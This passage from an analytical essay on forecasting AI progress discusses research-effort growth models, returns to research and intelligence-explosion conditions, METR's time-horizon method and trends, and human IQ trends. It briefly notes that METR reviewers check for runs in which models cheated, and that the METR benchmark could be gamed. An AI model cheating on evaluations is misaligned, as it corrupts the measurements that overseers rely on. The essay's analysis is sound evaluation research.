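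MacAskill and Moorhouse think that 25 is more likely to be too low, because it leaves out any improvement in how clever each copy is. They point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. One of their examples is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move and had advice from four world-class players. This is a fair point about the quality of researchers, but it also counts against measuring research effort in equivalent workers. If no number of ordinary players can match Kasparov, then 25 times as many ordinary AI researchers may not match an exceptional one either.

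### Growth in the number of human researchers

The 4% figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which studies how much research it takes to keep technology advancing. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as an upper bound on the current growth rate of human research effort. About ten million people work in research, and their number cannot grow faster than the population forever. World population is growing at about 1% a year, and that rate is falling.

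The human workforce in AI research itself has grown far faster. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Ho and Whitfill that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, and a similar figure for AI laboratories generally since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. So a good deal of recent progress in AI is due to a rapid increase in the number of people working on it. This growth cannot continue for long, because at 2.3-fold a year 10,000 employees would become ten million in a little over eight years.

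### How many times faster

Growing 25-fold in a year means growing by 2,400%. Dividing that by 4% gives 600, which is where "more than 500x" comes from. The division is correct, but the ratio depends on the length of the period. For the same two trends, monthly growth is 30.8% and 0.33%, a ratio of 94, and two-year growth is 62,400% and 8.2%, a ratio of about 7,600.

Continuous growth rates avoid this problem, because their ratio is the same whatever the period:

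ln 25 / ln 1.04 ≈ 82

At these rates, AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort every 17.7 years, which is 82 times as long. The table also gives doubling times for MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios and for the lower efficiency estimate. The last column shows how long AI researchers as good as human experts would take to outnumber ten million human researchers, starting from the population of 100,000 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use as an illustration.

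| Scenario | AI growth per year | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of continuous rates | Months to outnumber people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current trends | 25-fold | 600 | 82 | 17 |
| Current trends, lower efficiency estimate | 8-fold | 175 | 53 | 27 |
| Next decade, AI does not speed up its own software | 12-fold | 275 | 63 | 23 |
| Next decade, AI does speed up its own software | 50-fold | 1,225 | 100 | 14 |
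| Decade after parity, conservative | 5-fold | 100 | 41 | 35 |

The choice of scenario changes the final column by less than two years. Whether the true figure is 25 or 8 hardly affects who overtakes whom, provided that the AI researchers can do the whole job.

The choice between percentages and continuous rates affects one of the paper's claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress became 100 times slower, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, six times the human rate. But if the doubling time became 100 times longer, AI research effort would grow by only 3.3% a year, slightly slower than human research effort. Their conclusion holds for a large slowdown, but it holds for a hundredfold one only if the slowdown is measured in yearly percentages.

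### How long the trends can last

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect hardware growth to run into limits, probably within a decade. They estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before electricity supply and other constraints stop it. They assume that the hardware for running models also grows 10,000-fold and that training algorithms improve 1,000-fold. Multiplying these gives a hundred billion-fold increase over ten years, or about 12-fold a year. This scenario assumes that AI does not speed up progress in its own software.

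The 50-fold scenario adds a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms and data used to produce the next AI, without needing more chips. They give this roughly even odds. They also think there is a lot of room for these improvements, because a future model trained with about 10^29 operations would have used about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain does by adulthood. If that model were only as capable as a person, its training would be less efficient than human learning by the same factor.

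The conservative scenario assumes that when AI reaches parity, power constraints have already stopped training runs from growing, there is no software feedback loop, and the other trends have slowed by about 30%. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year for a decade, ending up about ten million times larger. The authors thought it likely that parity would come within two decades. The growth rate alone is not enough to estimate that date, which also depends on how much of a researcher's job AI can do today.

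### Better tools, linked trends and slowdowns

The AI figure rises whenever software or hardware improves, while the human figure counts researchers and leaves out most improvements in their tools. If AI tools doubled every human researcher's output each year, human research effort would grow about 2.1-fold a year, and the ratio of continuous growth rates would fall from 82 to 4.4.

One reply is that AI research effort is defined to include whatever people could not have produced without AI, so adding the benefit of AI tools to the human side would count it twice. The human figure also leaves out gains from ordinary equipment, but nobody thinks that better microscopes double a scientist's output every year. This definition avoids double counting but makes the estimate less useful, because it compares AI with unaided people. The estimate can't show whether a researcher who works with AI is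 falling behind AI working alone, since all the gains from their partnership are credited to AI.

Multiplying 10 by 2.5 also treats the two trends as independent. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would have less reason to pay for chips, and both factors would shrink. If the 10 dropped to 3 and the 2.5 to 1.5, the product would be 4.5 instead of 25. In their slower scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse partly allow for this by assuming that every tenfold increase in training computation comes with a 5.4-fold improvement in algorithms, so when one slows, the other does too. They don't model a loss of confidence among investors.

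Many technologies improve quickly at first and then level off, as happened with the cost of sequencing a genome. In early 2025 there were signs that AI might be doing the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves mention that making the initial training runs bigger was bringing smaller gains than before. The reason to expect the trends to continue was that they had already lasted so long. The computation used in training had grown about a hundred million-fold since 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. A long trend can still end, but its length alone gives little reason to expect it to end in any particular year. By November 2026 progress had sped up rather than slowed, and much of the debate was about why.

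Bottlenecks are a more lasting difficulty. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work 1,000 times faster, the researcher saves at most a fifth of the time and gets through about 25% more work. This is usually why impressive test scores have translated into smaller gains at work, and defenders of the 25-fold estimate accept it. Their estimate applies only once AI can contribute as much to research as people do, so its relevance depends largely on whether AI reaches that point.

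### From research effort to technology

Research effort is an input, and much of it goes to waste. To work out what a given increase would achieve, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = α S^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

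Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find in every industry, product and firm they looked at. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. For the whole economy, they assume λ = 0.75 and estimate β = 2.4. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

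To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology must advance ten times as fast. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, raising the pace tenfold at once requires about 21.5 times as many of them. Ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining that pace requires 40% more researchers every year, a further 29-fold increase over the decade. In total, the world would need about 620 times its present research effort.

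Even the conservative scenario supplies far more than that. But a ten million-fold increase in research effort raises the level of technology only about 50-fold, equivalent to over 300 years of progress at the present rate. To allow for the experiments and equipment that thinking cannot replace, MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort. They still find more than enough, though the 10,000-fold figure is a guess. The exponents are also less certain than their decimal places imply, because they come from a period in which research effort grew about twentyfold, and the calculation applies them to growth half a million times as large.

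### When AI research on AI speeds itself up

The same equation shows when a software feedback loop would sustain itself. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. The number of researchers is then the available hardware C multiplied by A, because more efficient software runs more researchers on the same chips. Ord makes this substitution and gets

dA/dt = α C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

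If hardware stays fixed, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if the ratio is above 1. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much research as the one before. If the returns are 1.5, a doubling makes AI software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips do research 2.8 times as fast and the next doubling takes less time. If the returns are 0.8, research becomes only 1.7 times as fast, so the next doubling takes longer.

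In the table, the first doubling of cumulative research takes a year and there is no duplication of work.

| Returns to research | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20.2 years | 256-fold |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.07 | 7.8 months | 8.1 years | about 1,700-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |
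| 2 | 17 hours | 2 years | about a million-fold |

Whether returns are above or below 1 determines growth in the very long run but makes little difference over the first ten doublings. Growth with returns of 1.07 is technically explosive, but it looks much like steady exponential growth for years. People are still overtaken with returns of 0.8, because efficiency rises 256-fold in twenty years on fixed hardware.

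With returns of 2, the tenth doubling takes 17 hours, much less than companies need to train a large model. Ord argues that economists' equations are wrong here because they assume each improvement contributes to further research immediately. In practice, a person or an AI has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. If that cycle has a fixed length, AI ability cannot go to infinity at a definite date, however large the improvement in each cycle. The cycle would have to shrink rapidly towards zero for that to happen.

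Ord also finds a case that the power-law equation doesn't cover. If dA/dt = A log A, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. A loop could therefore accelerate for a long time without showing the growth described in the bottom row of the table.

### Estimates of the returns

Returns to research can exceed 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy imply returns of 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3, so an AI that improved its own software no more readily than people improve technology in general would not set off an intelligence explosion. Returns are much higher for computer chips, even though Thorstad cites an eighteen-fold rise in the research needed to double chip density. That rise is just over four doublings of research effort, and density doubled about 21 times in the same period, which puts returns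 at around 5.

AI software falls between the two. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who framed the debate in these terms in 2025, estimated returns of between 1 and 4 by comparing how quickly performance doubled in several areas of software with how quickly research inputs grew. Tadepalli lists this alongside published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, from Erdil and colleagues, and 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, both from Ho and Whitfill. Tadepalli's own central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

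These estimates divide one uncertain growth rate by another. Tadepalli's numerator is the yearly gain in efficiency, about 2.5-fold after pooling four measurements, and the denominator is growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold. A head count leaves out the computing power that researchers use and any help they get from AI. If the true input had grown threefold a year, the returns would be 0.84 and the loop would fade. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises the same problem with estimates for vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), whose ranges lie on both sides of 1. It is also unclear how far a result about chess programs applies to something as broad as the ability to do research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence only that a software-driven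 explosion is possible, and the estimates support little more than that.

### Work that AI cannot yet do

All of this assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli drops that assumption and considers the period when AI is still taking over the work. Efficiency (the amount of research each chip delivers on tasks AI can do) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) then both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow down everything else. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the number of artificial researchers.

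Tadepalli bases the measure of capability on METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Just under half of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power. Converting task length into a share of research work is harder. Tadepalli assumes that working time in AI research is spread over short and long tasks in the same way as in METR's set of 96 timed tasks. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work left to people. Nobody knows whether METR's tasks, which its staff picked for testing models, resemble AI research in this respect. The lowest share Tadepalli considers is 30% per doubling.

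On the central figures, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, and only the returns for efficiency might fall below it. Both exceed the threshold in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and efficiency alone falls short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth by that rate produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

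The model covers only the chips that run artificial researchers. Those researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can do so easily, the condition on returns to research decides the outcome, as before. If it cannot, fixed hardware caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a human team of constant size could set off an explosion without any AI. Published estimates of how well researchers and computing power can replace each other range from hardly at all to easily.

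### Davidson's three stages

In November 2026, METR assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because models were better at the work and improving faster than he had realized. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with hardware held fixed.

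Davidson's reasons follow the three stages of a feedback loop, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

His view changed most on how much labour a better model supplies. A moderate rise in the index had recently brought a large rise in how much useful research work AI could do.

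The need for experiments could limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Some economists had argued that extra labour would make almost no difference unless computing power also grew faster. Davidson thinks the evidence rules this out, because extra labour had already made progress about twice as fast without faster growth in computing power. But he had always found it more plausible that a shortage of computing power would start to matter later, and a twofold speed-up does not rule that out. Some of the best algorithms may also show their advantage only in very large training runs, in which case AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble finding them. METR said it foresaw no bottlenecks, which is some evidence against this worry.

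Davidson became only slightly more optimistic about the last link, from research effort to better AI, which depends on the returns to research. Some of the recent speed-up happened because progress had become easier, for instance through advances in reinforcement learning, and he counts this as a sign of higher returns. People who think AI labour contributed little to the speed-up should raise their estimate of returns more than those who think it caused most of it, because something else must explain the faster progress.

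He concludes that an intelligence explosion "still could go either way". He expects the full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress does not keep accelerating.

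## Measured rates of AI improvement

Growth models base AI's rate of improvement mostly on prices, chips and staff numbers. To measure the rate directly, researchers have to give successive machines the same test. To compare them with people, they also need human scores on that test.

### A test for search engines and schoolchildren

Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, describe an early attempt at a common test for machines and people. Twenty psychologists weighted its 15 parts. Some parts checked whether a machine could take in a question and give an answer as text, sound or pictures, and others covered facts, translation, arithmetic and sorting. Five parts tested what they called "knowledge innovation", such as completing analogies, finding patterns and making up stories. In 2014 they gave the test to 50 search engines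 and 150 people, 50 each aged 6, 12 and 18.

The 18-year-olds scored 97 out of 100, the 12-year-olds 84.5 and the six-year-olds 55.5. The best search engine, Google, scored 26.5, and every engine scored zero for knowledge innovation. Liu and Shi concluded that machines were improving quickly at low-level skills but very slowly at high-level ones, and suggested that people might keep the high-level work.

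Google's total was low mostly because knowledge innovation carried 60 of the 100 points. On the other 40, Google scored 26.5 and the six-year-olds scored 25.5. The innovation questions were easy for people, such as picking the odd one out among a snake, a tree, a tiger, a dog and a rabbit. But an engine got credit only if its first search result contained the right answer, so someone had to have published that answer already. More seriously, Liu and Shi tested the engines only once, so their data could not show that machines were improving slowly at innovation. They recommended repeating the test every year.

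Today's language models answer all of these questions easily and also find new results in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

### How METR measures a time horizon

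Most tests wear out within a few years, because the best models come to get nearly everything right. METR gets a longer scale by rating each task by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. The set in use for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours.
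2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, its staff use expert estimates or the times from their own quality checks.
3. It runs the model six times on each task, with software that lets the model use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
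4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

The curve in the fourth step has the same S shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the chance of success is

p(t) = σ(β (log h − log t))

where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the bracket is zero and p is one half. METR then plots log h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows 2^(12/d)-fold a year.

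A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the AI's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a regular employee might need much less time.

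### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best public models' horizon had risen from about an hour to as much as 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

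A forecast depends heavily on which rate it uses. Going from one hour to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take 6.4 years at the older rate and 3.3 years at the newer one.

The estimates between the two dates complicate the conclusion that progress doubled in speed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, replaced some tasks, added others, and recalculated the trend for several periods.

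| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent public models, harder tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

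The estimated doubling time depends most on the period chosen. By January 2026, models released since 2024 already had a doubling time of about three months, shorter than the November figure. So most of the change from seven months to 3.6 comes from a faster pace that began around 2024, which averaging from 2019 had obscured. Horizons show little sign that the pace rose again during 2026.

Measured growth also depends on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, growth since 2023 rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, because the estimates for old models fell and those for recent ones rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which naturally happens when tasks are added without a strict rule for choosing them. The difference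 in growth is within the margin of error, but a forecaster who extends the trend for five years would get a horizon about seven times longer with the new tasks than with the old.

### Tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI's growth factor had risen, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a definite date. Flexible curves can fit past data well and still predict badly, so it fitted each curve to the results of earlier AI models and scored it on how well it predicted the results of models from the following six months.

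Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. The timing of this change agrees with the dates in METR's estimates.

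The shape of the acceleration is much less certain, because several other curves fit individual measures nearly as well. Two straight lines would mean that the pace changed once and then held steady, while a hyperbola would mean the kind of explosion that Good expected. Epoch AI's data are fairly convincing evidence against a constant pace since 2023, but they don't show which of these curves is right.

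WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies have tried hardest to improve their models.

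METR looked for a more recent acceleration at Anthropic, where its staff worked from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

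The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, and the size of a point is partly a convention.

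In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump from Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks newer, unreleased models' scores rule this out. He also reports that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes wishful analysis a less likely explanation for the result.

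METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. The split between AI and other causes matters to the feedback loop that Davidson describes, and it is the part outsiders are least able to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

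The central estimate could still be right despite these restrictions, and METR had some freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, the index scores available to the public support a speed-up of between slight and threefold, and the public has to trust METR on the rest.

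### Crossing the human range

The human range on a task is the gap between a weak human performer and the best one. If this range is narrow, machines will pass nearly everyone at about the same time.

Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. All human brains have the same basic design and differ far less from one another than from a chimpanzee's brain or a mouse's. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale that includes other animals. AI might therefore take decades to reach the village idiot's level and very little time to get from there to Einstein's. People who think of that distance as most of the scale would see a sudden leap, even if the AI had been improving steadily.

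AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, tested whether the range of human ability is narrow by looking up when machines reached different levels within it. The range does not look narrow, at least in games.

| Task | Levels compared | Approximate time to cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any person | 40 years |
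| Go | Beginner to better than any person | More than 30 years |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Chess programs took 30 years to cross a wide range of human skill. In 1967, Mac Hack played in human tournaments at a rating of about 1,400, typical of a modest club player. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800. The 1,400-point difference corresponds to odds of roughly 3,000 to one in favor of the stronger player. Machines covered it at about 47 points a year, which multiplied their odds against a given opponent by only 1.3 annually.

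Machines sometimes moved through the range of human skill at an uneven pace. In 2012 the Go program Zen beat a professional, Takemiya Masaki, but only with a four-stone head start. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, without a handicap. Progress from strong amateur to world champion took a small part of the total time.

Yudkowsky and AI Impacts are partly measuring different things, since Yudkowsky's claim concerns the design of brains and AI Impacts measures performance. People whose brains are almost identical in design can perform very differently after ten years of practice. Performance matters more for forecasting when AI will overtake people at a task, and the board games are evidence against a narrow human range. However, the list of tasks is not a fair sample. It may understate how long machines take to cross the human range, because it leaves out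 any task on which they have been stuck within that range for decades. It may also overstate the time, because the people who wrote chess programs in the 1960s had tiny computers and little money.

A wide range can also take little time to cross if progress is fast. At tenfold growth a year, a machine would cover a 3,000-fold range in about three and a half years. Software offers a smaller example, the 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between outside contractors and maintainers on METR's own code. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model would reach any given horizon in maintainers' hours 8 to 15 months after reaching the same number in contractors' hours. With a doubling time of seven months the delay would be 16 to 29 months. (Familiarity with the code explains much of that difference, so it isn't a measure of the whole human range in programming.)

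### Too few long tasks

METR's trend has become unusually influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it widely, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Yet *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models were in 2025. The subjects of these tasks were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems and lengthen the models' time horizons, perhaps without intending to.

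METR has since expanded its set of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But in the January 2026 set, it had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also reports that the results depend on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, by up to 100%.

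Estimates for the strongest models became very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In January 2026 Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too low. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, which suggests that the first guess may have been about right. But they used harder tasks, and nobody knows exactly how to convert scores between the two sets.

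METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the time humans take to complete each task. An error as large as the typical difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This makes sense mathematically, because getting every human time wrong by the same factor moves the line on METR's logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope.

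An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If the time a typical professional needs were proportional to METR's figure raised to the power 1.1, each doubling of METR's horizon would be a 2.14-fold increase in the professional's time. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 3.3 months, so METR would be understating the pace.

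Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem: doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. He fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about an hour, so part of the rapid growth between them came in a range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. More recent progress looks better in light of this finding, because horizons have kept doubling quickly even where difficulty rises more steeply with task length.

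### Work that a program cannot mark

Another objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work, which more tasks and better timing would not fix. Real jobs usually involve other people, half-stated goals and unwritten knowledge. METR accepts this, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks and that performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of letting a program check it.

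Training helps explain the gap, because reinforcement learning requires a quick and reliable way to recognize success. A program that can grade a benchmark test can also grade millions of practice attempts, so AI companies can train directly for almost any skill that benchmarks measure well. Choosing promising research projects is harder to train for, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was right.

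METR's November 2026 tests included some of this less checkable work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

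Liu and Shi mistook a very low score for a very low rate of improvement, and the same mistake would be easy to make here. A test that every model fails can't show how fast they are approaching success, and a model might go from producing no useful designs to producing several within a year. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But the steady doubling time comes from tasks with checkable answers, and no comparable series yet exists for judgement.

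AI models also fall short at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest claim about the size of the gap, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and gets 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Much of this difference arises because neither company was using the best model overall. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33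 and 41.

Even those ratios would matter less than they seem to if they stayed constant, because real work would improve as fast as the benchmark. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be a year and a half behind. When METR compared different fields, it found that horizons grew exponentially in the others as well, but from different levels. If two fields' horizons are a thousandfold apart and both grow tenfold a year, the field with the shorter horizons is three years behind.

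Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, the benchmark trend would be a poor guide to when AI could do most jobs. But four months is a short period, and an 80% threshold is hard to reach on messy data. If a fifth of the tasks people give to AI are impossible, or lack information that nobody could guess, then no model can exceed 80%, however able, and the measured horizon will stay short. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. To separate impossible tasks from real failures, a company would have to give a sample of the same requests to skilled employees and record how many they could complete.

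## Measured trends in human intelligence

A forecast that treats human ability as fixed sets the human growth factor to 1. Psychologists can check this assumption because they have given similar intelligence tests to successive generations for more than a century. Average scores rose for most of the twentieth century in nearly every country with data, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise has since slowed, and in several countries scores have fallen.

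Because each new edition of an IQ test resets the average score to 100, researchers measure changes in average performance by giving the same people an old and a new edition, or by giving one unchanged test to people born in different years. If people score lower on the new edition, the population's performance improved between the two editions.

### A century of rising scores

In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Gains varied by type of test.

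| Kind of test | Example | Points gained per decade, whole period | Points gained per decade, latest stretch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | Continue 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.1 | 2.2 (1985–2013) |
| Spatial | Match a rotated cube | 3.0 | – |
| Full-scale (an average over many abilities) | A battery of subtests | 2.8 | 2.3 (since the mid-1970s) |
| Crystallized (acquired knowledge) | Name a capital city | 2.1 | 0.4 (1987–2011) |

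The full-scale gains add up to about 29 points. An average person in 2013 would have scored about 129 by the standards of 1909, higher than roughly 97% of people at that time.

Full-scale IQ scores rose at a very uneven pace. They gained less than a point per decade early in the twentieth century, 7.2 points per decade from the 1920s to the mid-1930s, and 2.1 from then until 1947. The rate then recovered to 3.0 before slowing again in the mid-1970s. Chalmers's figure of 90 points in 300 years is based on a steady gain. At the latest rate for crystallized tests, scores would rise only 12 points in that time.

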